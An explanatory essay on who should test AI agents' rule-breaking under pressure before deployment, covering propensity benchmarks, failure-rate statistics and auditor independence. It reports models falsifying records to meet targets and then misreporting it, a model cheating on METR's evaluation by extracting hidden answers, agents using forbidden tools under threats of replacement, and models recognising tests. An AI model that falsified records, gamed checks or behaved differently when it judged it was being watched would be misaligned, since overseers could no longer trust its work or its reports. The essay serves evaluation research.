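# Who should measure an AI model's behaviour under pressure before deployment, and who answers for the decision

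## Measuring, certifying and signing off are different jobs

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model or product before a company releases it or an organisation starts using it. Some tests measure capability, which is what a model can do, such as finding a security hole in a program. Others measure propensity, which is how often a model does something in given conditions. Tests of behaviour under pressure measure propensity. They examine what a model does when a goal, deadline, threat or insistent user gives it a reason to break a rule it otherwise keeps. Testers set up situations in which breaking the rule would help the model reach its goal, and count how often the model breaks it.

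The work done before a release includes at least five jobs, though people tend to speak of it all as "safety testing" or "approval". A different person may do each job, and any one of them can be left undone while the rest go ahead.

### The five jobs

*Measurement* means running tests and reporting the results with their uncertainty. Other industries usually take such terms from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary standard for the laboratories, inspectors and certifiers who check manufactured goods and management systems. It defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. "The model falsified a record in 7 of 200 runs" is a complete measurement in this sense, although it doesn't establish whether 7 is too many.

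*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, uses *verification* to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. If a developer reports those 200 runs, a verifier checks the logs to confirm that there were 200, on the version that the company means to sell. ISO/IEC uses a separate term, *validation*, for confirming that a claim is plausible for a specific future use. Whether 200 simulated runs are relevant to a real office is a question of validation, which even perfect logs cannot answer.

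*Certification* is a statement by a named party that a system or organisation meets a stated standard. ISO/IEC uses the term only for statements by an independent body, and calls a supplier's own statement a "declaration". Both kinds of statement have a scope, the range of objects they cover, and ISO/IEC warns that neither is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

*Sign-off* is the decision that a system may be released or used, made by someone with authority to refuse. ISO/IEC uses "decision" for the conclusion that somebody has or has not demonstrated that the requirements are met, which does not itself give permission to release or use the system. A closer model is the US government's authorisation to operate, which federal agencies require for their information systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security authorization to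 operate* as a management decision in which a senior official authorises the system and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, to individuals and to others. A pass mark does not include that acceptance, so if a tester reports a failure rate of 3.5 per cent, somebody else still has to decide whether to accept it.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), from NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, similarly says that those responsible must be able to assure others that their systems are trustworthy, and must face consequences when the systems are not. It draws on a definition by the philosophers Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in which an agent justifies its conduct to a forum that asks questions and passes judgment. Publishing a test report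 does not meet that definition unless someone who receives it can act on it.

People in the field use these words in different ways. In August 2026, NIST was still asking the public, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI. The comment period closed on October 6.

### One job without another

OpenAI provided a clear public example of a company not acting on its testers' concerns. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly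 off. The company went ahead because the automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

Those testers look slightly more prescient in hindsight than they were. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. According to the same account, OpenAI also had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were working on related questions. It therefore approved the model without directly measuring the behaviour that failed. The company did test for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests mostly to track progress and not to block a launch, so it had no set process for bringing even a bad result to the person deciding. OpenAI has since promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and to block a launch on qualitative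 warnings even when the numbers look good.

A certificate for the wrong system is a harder failure to notice, because every statement on it may be true. Suppose a certifier examines a chat assistant that can only answer questions. Six months later the supplier gives it the power to edit customer records but keeps showing buyers the same certificate. The certifier made no mistake, but the certificate doesn't cover the product those buyers are considering. Brundage and colleagues expect this to happen routinely with AI, because changes to the model or the software around it can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when one of them no longer holds.

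### Release and use, model and system

The wrong-system problem arises because two organisations usually make separate decisions about different objects. The developer, which trains a model or substantially extends it, decides whether to release the model. The deployer decides whether to use a system containing the model in its own work or services. The EU AI Act (2024) names both steps. "Placing on the market" means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time, and "putting into service" means supplying a system for first use by a deployer, or for the supplier's own use, for its intended purpose.

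A model and a system are also different things in that law. According to a recital of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed existing definitions, found that most drew the boundary badly, and proposed a usable one. They define the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and the system as the model plus additional components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. In an office agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, those components also include the software it uses to open and change files. The European Commission treats agents as covered by the rules for systems and general-purpose models, not as a separate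 legal category.

The distinction between model and system matters for behaviour under pressure because, according to Sun and colleagues, the capacity to act lies in the system. A model produces text or a choice of action, and the surrounding software carries it out. A model that invents a record in a laboratory test does no harm in a product that cannot write records, but one that behaved well in conversation may do worse once a deployer gives it a quota and a database. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court found the developers of an app called AlienChat guilty of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because their system-level components had drawn out the behaviour.

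The developer and the deployer sign off on different decisions. The developer decides whether customers at large should have the model, for uses it can only partly foresee. The deployer decides whether to use one system for one job in one place. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) gives reasons to hold both accountable: developers make the critical early choices and know things about the model that nobody else does, while the context of use shapes the actual effects and some risks cannot be found before deployment. One organisation can also hold both roles. A deployer that trains a purchased model further becomes a developer too, and when OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, it decides on release and use together.

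### Who could do the measuring

Six kinds of measurer come up repeatedly in this debate. The developer's own *product team* is closest to the model and tests as it builds. A *separate team inside the developer* can test a model it didn't build. NIST's *Appendix A*, part of its guidance on managing AI risk, recommends a similar division, in which the people who verify and validate are ideally not the people who test. A *paid outside evaluator* is a firm or non-profit under contract. In the closest arrangement it is "embedded", working inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. A *government institute* may test models before release, as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have done. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by these two bodies found safety issues that developers then fixed. A *licensed certifier*, or independent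 verification organisation, is a private body that a state licenses to check developers against set safety outcomes. The last is the *deployer*.

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessors by their relation to the object they examine. A *first party* is the person or organisation that provides the object, or is the object. A *second party* has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. A *third party* is independent of the provider and has no user interest. These labels depend on control and interest, and the standard cautions that they do not track who signed a contract with whom. A consultant who audits on behalf of a supplier and under its control is therefore doing first-party work, and a regulator that protects consumers can be a second party because it represents users. The standard has terms for a supplier's statement and an independent body's statement but none for a second party's, so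 a deployer that tests a system thoroughly and finds it sound has no standard term for the statement it then makes.

Writers on AI audits use "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" differently, so the phrase "third-party tested" is ambiguous. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes an evaluation firm paid by the developer as a second party because of the contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and keeps "third-party" for those the company has not hired, including journalists and regulators. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call the paid firm a third party, even though its pay may disqualify it as external oversight. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the firm's label depends on whether the developer controls the work. A developer's separate internal team is first-party under that standard but second-party in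 *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), which reserves "first-party" for the people who built the system. The ISO/IEC sense is the most useful of these because it is based directly on control, which is the main reason independence might matter.

### An invented case: the insurer's claims agent

In this invented case, an insurer wants an AI agent to handle simple household claims. It buys access to a general-purpose model from a developer and does not train the model further. Its software team connects the model to the claims system so that the agent can read documents, write to claimants and repairers, add notes to the claim file, and close a claim. Under the insurer's rules, a claim may close only when the file contains a note that the repairer has confirmed the cost. The insurer also sets the claims department a target of closing nine in ten simple claims by the last working day of each month.

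The fear is that, when a repairer has not replied by the last afternoon of the month, the agent will falsely write in the file that the repairer confirmed the cost by telephone, and close the claim. The claimant may then get the wrong sum, and a supervisor who later checks the file will find it in order, because the false note is what the supervisor would check.

Several parties could test for this, and several could say no to something. The two groups overlap less than one might expect.

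| Party | What it could test | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's product team | The model, in simulated office work | Release, if the company gives it that power |
| Separate team inside the developer | The same, without having built the model | Release, if its objection binds anyone |
| Outside evaluator that the developer pays | The model, as far as the contract allows | Its endorsement |
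| Government institute | The model, by agreement or under a law | Only what a law empowers it to refuse |
| Licensed certifier | The developer's models and practices, against set outcomes | The certificate |
| Insurer's software team | The finished agent, in a copy of the claims system | To hand the agent over |
| Insurer's risk staff, or an evaluator they hire | The finished agent, with the month-end target in place | Whatever their mandate covers |
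| Insurer's purchasing department | Nothing itself; it can demand evidence | The purchase |
| Insurer's head of claims, and above that its board | Nothing itself; they read the results | Use of the agent |

The developer's staff know the model best, but they will normally never see this claims system or hear of its target. The insurer's staff can see both but cannot examine how the developer trained the model. An outside evaluator might have the skill to test the model or the claims system, but has no power over whether the model is released or used. The head of claims can stop the agent, but also runs the department that has to meet the target. If a false note later costs a claimant money, a court or regulator may ask any of them to answer for it.

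The precise question to put to the insurer, or to anybody else, is therefore which party should do each job and what that party must be able to do for its answer to be worth relying on. Asking only whether the agent was tested is too vague.

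## What a test of behaviour under pressure measures

A test of behaviour under pressure produces a failure rate, the share of runs in which a model broke a rule. The rate depends on the model, the situation the tester built, the pressure in it, and what the tester counted as breaking the rule. So two competent testers can report very different rates for the same model, and someone who sees only the rates cannot tell why.

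### What counts as a failure

The false note in the insurer's claim file could be an ordinary error or a failure under pressure. If the agent misread a repairer's email and recorded a confirmation that the repairer never gave, it made an ordinary error, which would probably be as common on the 3rd of the month as on the last day. It failed under pressure if it invented the confirmation because the claim had to close that day. The note may be word for word the same in both cases, but a tester can separate the two problems by removing the deadline and seeing whether false notes become rarer.

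Testers also distinguish pressure from attack. A claimant who hides instructions to the agent in an uploaded invoice wants the agent to break the rule. Pressure can exist without anyone wanting that, as when the head of claims would like the agent to meet the target and keep the rule. Insistent users fall in between, and some tests mix pressure and attack. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) combines ordinary users who keep pushing with deliberate attempts to trick a model out of its safety training, and its overall score covers both.

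A model's good behaviour means little if the model can't do the work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on office tasks and found that one small model, gpt-oss-20b, often never touched the work software, so some of its runs were clean only because it did nothing. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by letting the agent take the forbidden action just by calling a tool that needed no inputs. It found almost no relation between a model's rating for general ability and its failure rate (a correlation of 0.10). Petrova and Burden, using a different index of ability and 19 models, found that more capable models behaved considerably better (a correlation of 0.72). These results differ too much to justify inferring a model's behaviour under pressure from its capability scores.

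### Kinds of pressure

Targets and deadlines are the most familiar kind of pressure. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents performance targets that they could not honestly meet. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, attributed the other 25 patients' results to data entry errors without evidence and overwrote them so that those patients would qualify.

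Repeated insistence puts pressure on a model through conversation. In one of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a start-up accelerator, and the model passes if it keeps to its criticism until the user gives a real reason to change it. Threats to the system's own operation are less common in offices, but testers include them because a model might break rules to avoid being shut down. Sehwag and colleagues sent agents messages that began with rumours of replacement and ended with warnings that it was imminent.

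Another kind of pressure comes from rewards for appearing to succeed. In some of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a checking script has a loophole that lets an agent pass without doing the work. For example, a script may check that a safety log exists but not what it contains. An agent could exploit the insurer's check of the claim file in the same way.

The pressure can also be mild. Lee and colleagues only told agents to see the task through and sent up to six automatic reminders when they stopped early. Developers of commercial agents commonly include such instructions, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful.

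### How a test works

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early experiment using this method. GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure to perform, traded on an inside tip and then hid its reason for the trade from its manager. Later testers have made the procedure more systematic.

The tester first writes a *scenario* in which the agent cannot both reach the goal and follow the rule. For the insurer, the scenario might use a copy of the claims system, set on the last afternoon of the month, when the department is one claim short of its target and a repairer never replies. The scenario must also give the agent an honest option, such as leaving the claim open and reporting why.

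The tester then runs a *baseline*, the same scenario without the pressure. Without one, a high failure rate might only mean that the model is always careless about that rule. Lee and colleagues ran each task that contained a rule both with and without the instruction to finish. They also ran a version with no rule, in which the same action was allowed, to catch agents that looked obedient because they refused to act.

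*Graded pressure* shows how much pressure a model withstands before it fails, which a single failure rate at maximum pressure would hide. Sehwag and colleagues used 12 levels. For time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages went from automated notices to demands from senior executives and board members. Among the runs that ended in failure, GPT-4o failed at level 5.8 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro at level 1.1.

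The tester repeats the runs because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same agent may follow the rule in one run and break it in the next.

A person or a program then has to judge each run. Ordinary code can do this when the violation leaves a clear trace. For example, Lee and colleagues checked the software's logs to see whether the agent had changed an item it was supposed to leave alone. A false sentence in a claim file is harder to detect automatically. Testers often give the transcript to another language model with written criteria and check a sample of its verdicts against human ones.

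### From a count to a rate

The result is a count of failures, which the tester should report as a rate with an interval. In the previous example, 7 failures in 200 runs give a rate of 3.5 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 7.1 per cent. If the true rate were below 1.4 per cent, 7 or more failures would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were above 7.1 per cent, 7 or fewer would be just as unusual. This is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which suits rare failures better than the usual textbook approximation.

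An interval is most necessary when the count is zero. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1 per cent and 300 runs, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. So 300 clean runs only just rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, at the usual standard of allowing a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. A handy approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3/*n*, which is again 1 per cent. (The two-sided interval, which divides the 5 per cent between both ends, goes up to 1.2 per cent.)

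Ruling out lower failure rates takes far more runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 by the same standard takes nearly 3,000 runs without a failure. None of the eight public test suites it reviewed was that large. Comparing two rare rates takes even more runs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, and showing that one model failed less often than another took a few hundred thousand runs.

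These sums are correct only if each run is a separate piece of evidence. A tester learns less about other scenarios from ten runs of one scenario than from one run of each of ten. Li and colleagues sensibly allowed for this when Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 80 runs. The runs came from 40 scenarios in two wordings each, so they calculated the upper limit on the failure rate from 40 cases and got 8.8 per cent. Treating all 80 runs as independent would have given 4.5 per cent, which is more reassuring than the test can justify.

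### What the experiments found

Sehwag and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They wrote 979 scenarios and combined each with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. Each task gave the agent a safe tool and a forbidden tool, with an explicit warning about the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returned an error. Across 12 models from 2024 and 2025, the average share of tasks in which the agent used the forbidden tool rose from 18.6 per cent without pressure to 46.9 per cent with it. The share rose from 2.2 to 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1 to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

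Some of that increase probably came from the length of the test rather than from pressure. The baseline allowed up to 12 turns, while the full test allowed up to 156 and counted a failure at any point, so the agent had many more chances to give up on a tool that never worked. The forbidden tools also involved hacking, biological and chemical hazards, and self-copying, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in claims handling.

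Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations and covering situations such as payments without the required approval and records under a legal hold. Over 13,968 runs, telling the agent to finish raised the violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent when the rule appeared in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 per cent when the user stated the same rule in the request. Where the rule appeared mattered more than the pressure. This is a concern for the insurer, whose rule about repairers probably sits in a procedures manual.

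The agents had generally seen the rules they broke. In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule's text had appeared before the agent first used a work tool. In one run, which closely resembles what the insurer fears, a finance chief had not yet signed a regulatory return. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B added a note saying he had approved it by email, submitted the return, and presented the approval as fact in its final report. An evaluator who relied on the agent's account would have missed this.

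For commercial models of 2026, the most useful figures come from Li and colleagues. They tested 12 models on 40 scenarios, once directly instructing the model to reach a target and once only describing the target as desirable. Failure rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 per cent. Newer versions were not reliably better. GPT-5.1, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, had failed in 6.3 per cent of runs on the same scenarios. When later asked to judge their own failed runs, most models usually recognised the conduct as unethical, and Grok 4.20 did so in 46 of 49 cases.

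Li and colleagues did not run the scenarios without a target, so they can rank models under pressure but cannot say how much the pressure changed the models' behaviour. Neither their experiment nor the one by Lee and colleagues covers the newest commercial systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since Li and colleagues ran their tests, and the more recent models that Lee and colleagues tested were all open ones, which anyone can download.

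Petrova and Burden provide the broadest evidence on conversation. They tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and acceptance of correction. The share of scenarios handled well ranged from 42.8 per cent for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In many scenarios, the pressure increases only if the model first shows signs of giving way, which saves effort on models that hold firm. This test has no unpressured baseline either. Its overall score includes deliberate attacks, so the scores for individual behaviours are more useful to a buyer worried about insistent customers.

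### How scoring changes the result

A test of capability shows how much the measurer's choices matter. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model cheated on some of the tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software. It then had to decide what to do with the runs where it found cheating.

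| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The model and its runs are the same in every row. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it published all of them with an explanation. If it had published only the first or only the last, readers could not have known that the estimate could vary by a factor of more than 20.

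A failure rate depends on what the testers count as a failure. Lee and colleagues counted a violation only when the agent changed the protected item, so an agent that tried to sign somebody else's name but gave up when the software rejected the signature would have counted as keeping the rule. A stricter tester could reasonably call the attempt a failure, especially if the real system has no such block. Li and colleagues counted intentional violations but not negligence. Anyone reporting a failure rate should therefore explain how they treated blocked attempts, careless mistakes and runs that crashed, and ideally give the rate under the main alternatives.

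### What a test can miss

Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, and may then behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A measured failure rate can therefore be too low or too high.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model mentioned being in a test in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation. Such counts are only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. In the research that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews,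 models that mention a test often behave more safely, but adding or removing such remarks in open models had at most small effects on their answers.

The zero for Claude Opus 4.7 in Li and colleagues' experiment may reflect steady good behaviour, or recognition of the test may have contributed to it. The result alone is not enough to tell which. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports, citing an Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the test.

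Automated judges introduce errors of their own. Petrova and Burden compared their judge with human raters on 50 conversations. The average scores agreed well (a correlation of 0.84), but the judge and the raters agreed on whether a conversation was a pass, borderline or a fail in only 70 per cent of cases, and agreed very little on its specific failings. The researchers had deliberately chosen many borderline cases, so agreement on a typical batch may be higher. Li and colleagues used four models as judges and found that three gave their own runs somewhat lenient scores. They excluded those self-assessments, which changed the verdict in 6 of 318 runs, but no human checked the final scores.

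I would worry most about whether the scenarios predict real use.

 

Two of Li and colleagues' scenarios asked models to do nearly the same work, checking experimental data against statistical thresholds and writing a report. Models failed in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5 per cent when it was for a grant renewal. If such a small change can matter so much, a failure rate from somebody else's scenario is weak evidence of how a model would behave in the insurer's claims system. Li and colleagues say that their results neither estimate failure rates in deployment nor support general safety certification. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested, though he still thought the findings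 could be very meaningful.

### The insurer's two reports

The insurer now receives two reports on the model behind its claims agent. The developer ran 1,000 simulations of general office work, and the model falsified a record in 3 of them. An outside evaluator ran 600 harder simulations, with a deadline that afternoon and a confirmation that never arrived, and the model falsified a record in 18.

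The developer's rate is 0.3 per cent (exact 95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.87 per cent), and the evaluator's is 3.0 per cent (1.8 to 4.7 per cent). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap alone does not show that either of them made a mistake or that the developer left out its bad runs.

Neither conclusion follows. The developer estimated how often the model falsifies records across ordinary office work, and the evaluator estimated how often it does so when honesty means missing a deadline. Both figures can be right. They would contradict each other only if both parties had run the same scenarios on the same version of the model and scored them the same way. Pooling the results doesn't help, because the combined rate of 1.3 per cent (21 failures in 1,600 runs) lies outside both intervals and depends mainly on how many runs each party did.

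Without a baseline, the evaluator's figure does not show that the deadline caused the failures, since the harder scenarios may be difficult for other reasons. If the 600 runs came from 30 scenarios, and two of them produced most of the failures, the interval understates the uncertainty. The insurer should ask about these points, and whether both parties counted false notes that the software blocked.

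The insurer can apply the two rates to its own workload. Suppose it handles 20,000 simple claims a year, and a tenth of them reach the last afternoon of the month without a confirmation. At the developer's rate, the other 18,000 would produce about 54 false notes. At the evaluator's rate, the 2,000 late claims would produce about 60. The total would be about 114, but a head of claims who had only the developer's rate would have expected 60. The estimate of 114 assumes that both rates carry over to the insurer's own claims system, which neither party has tested.

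## Whether the measurer should be independent

Faced with the insurer's two reports, many buyers would simply believe the outside evaluator over the developer. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The developer gains if the system passes.
2. That interest can bias a measurement even if nobody commits fraud.
3. An outside body does not have the interest.
4. An outside body can measure well enough.

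The claims about the developer hold up fairly well. The claims about outside bodies are true of only some of them, depending mostly on who chose them, who pays them and what else they sell.

### What the developer stands to gain

A developer can release a model that passes and start charging for it. If the model fails, the developer has to spend more on training or let a competitor release one first.

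A bad release also harms the developer, which gives it good reason to find out what its model does before the public does. OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic update within days. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

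A developer has reason to want accurate results from tests it runs for its own use. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) notes that companies often keep internal evaluations private, and that pressure to disclose them may make the evaluations less rigorous. The incentive changes when the result goes to a customer or a regulator, because a flattering result then helps the developer more than an accurate one, at least until something goes wrong. The developer also receives revenue from a release before the losses occur, and some of the losses fall on other people, such as a claimant whose file contains a false note.

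So the premise holds for results that a developer publishes or uses to get approval, and much less for the tests it uses to find faults. The same goes for the insurer's head of claims.

### How honest testing can mislead

Suppose a model falsifies a record in 3 per cent of runs. The chance that a suite of 100 independent runs shows no failures is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8 per cent. A developer that runs one suite and reports it will get this misleading result about one time in 20.

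Now suppose the developer runs five suites and reports the best one. The chance that at least one suite has no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵, or about 22 per cent. If one does, the developer can truthfully publish "no failures in 100 runs" about a model that fails 3 per cent of the time.

This can happen without anyone lying. Perhaps the software crashed during one suite, another used an early version of the instructions, and the automated judge seemed too strict in a third. Each is a legitimate reason to discard a result. The bias comes from looking for such reasons only when a suite contains failures. A team that keeps re-running until it gets a suite with no failures will need 21 suites on average, which isn't many when the runs are automated.

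There is evidence of this kind of bias in other industries. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of a single credit rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the size of the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The study supports the claim that interest biases measurement, but because both teams worked for the same company, it also suggests that a separate team of insiders can avoid some of the bias.

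### Registering tests in advance

A developer can prevent selective reporting without outside testers, so the risk of it is a weak argument for using them. Before the first run, the developer's own tester writes down the model version, the scenarios, the number of runs and the scoring rules, and files this plan with someone who will not let the tester alter it. Afterwards the tester reports every run.

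If the developer registers one suite, its chance of a misleadingly clean result stays at 4.8 per cent. If it registers five, it has to report all 500 runs. It should expect about 15 failures, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 4 million. If the five suites show 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 failures, for example, reporting only the best gives a rate of zero, while reporting them all gives 3.0 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from about 1.7 to 4.9 per cent. With registration, running extra suites makes the estimate more precise instead of giving the developer more chances to report a clean result. Brundage and colleagues recommend registration for AI audits for this reason, borrowing the practice from the sciences.

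A developer that finds failures should retrain the model and test it again, but it has to register the new version separately and leave the old result on the record.

Registration does not stop a tester from choosing easy scenarios, or from rehearsing privately and registering only once the model does well. To catch private rehearsals, someone would have to compare the registered plan with the developer's computing records, and a sceptical customer probably has little reason to trust the developer to do this.

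Hiring outsiders alone doesn't remove the problem either. A developer could commission five outside firms to run 100 tests each and publish only the cleanest report, which gives the same 22 per cent. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are legitimate concerns. But readers also need to know how many assessments began, not just how many were published.

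### When an outside body has the same interest

Arthur Andersen was the outside auditor of the US energy company Enron, and it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. An auditor's conflict of interest can therefore come from a contract unrelated to the audit, and a fair audit fee would not have removed Andersen's.

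After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the US financial regulator argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies continued to hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired the auditor in every market they knew of.

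The Enron lesson applies to the first evaluators embedded in an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from the inside, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. NPR reported that Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions include that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Nobody has shown that the arrangement has biased a result, but Andersen's conflict also existed before anybody knew of the harm.

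### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paid outside auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission, pay for and submit a yearly audit. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

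Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and required each to use an auditor picked at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other plants kept the old system.

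Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

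The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms. But some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat readings.

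About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new arrangement. Most of this was water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed, probably because accurate measurement changed the plants' conduct where the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

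Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they introduced the accuracy bonus, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, an auditor could keep a higher fee without measuring more carefully if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose them, even with repeat readings. The money in the pool came from research funds, so the experiment did not test a levy on the audited plants.

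### What could carry over to AI

An organisation other than the developer could assign evaluators and pay them a flat fee high enough for them to do the work properly. Repeat testing might work better for AI than for factories, whose waste water changes between visits. A developer can freeze a version of a model, and a second team can then run the same scenarios on it or rescore the saved transcripts.

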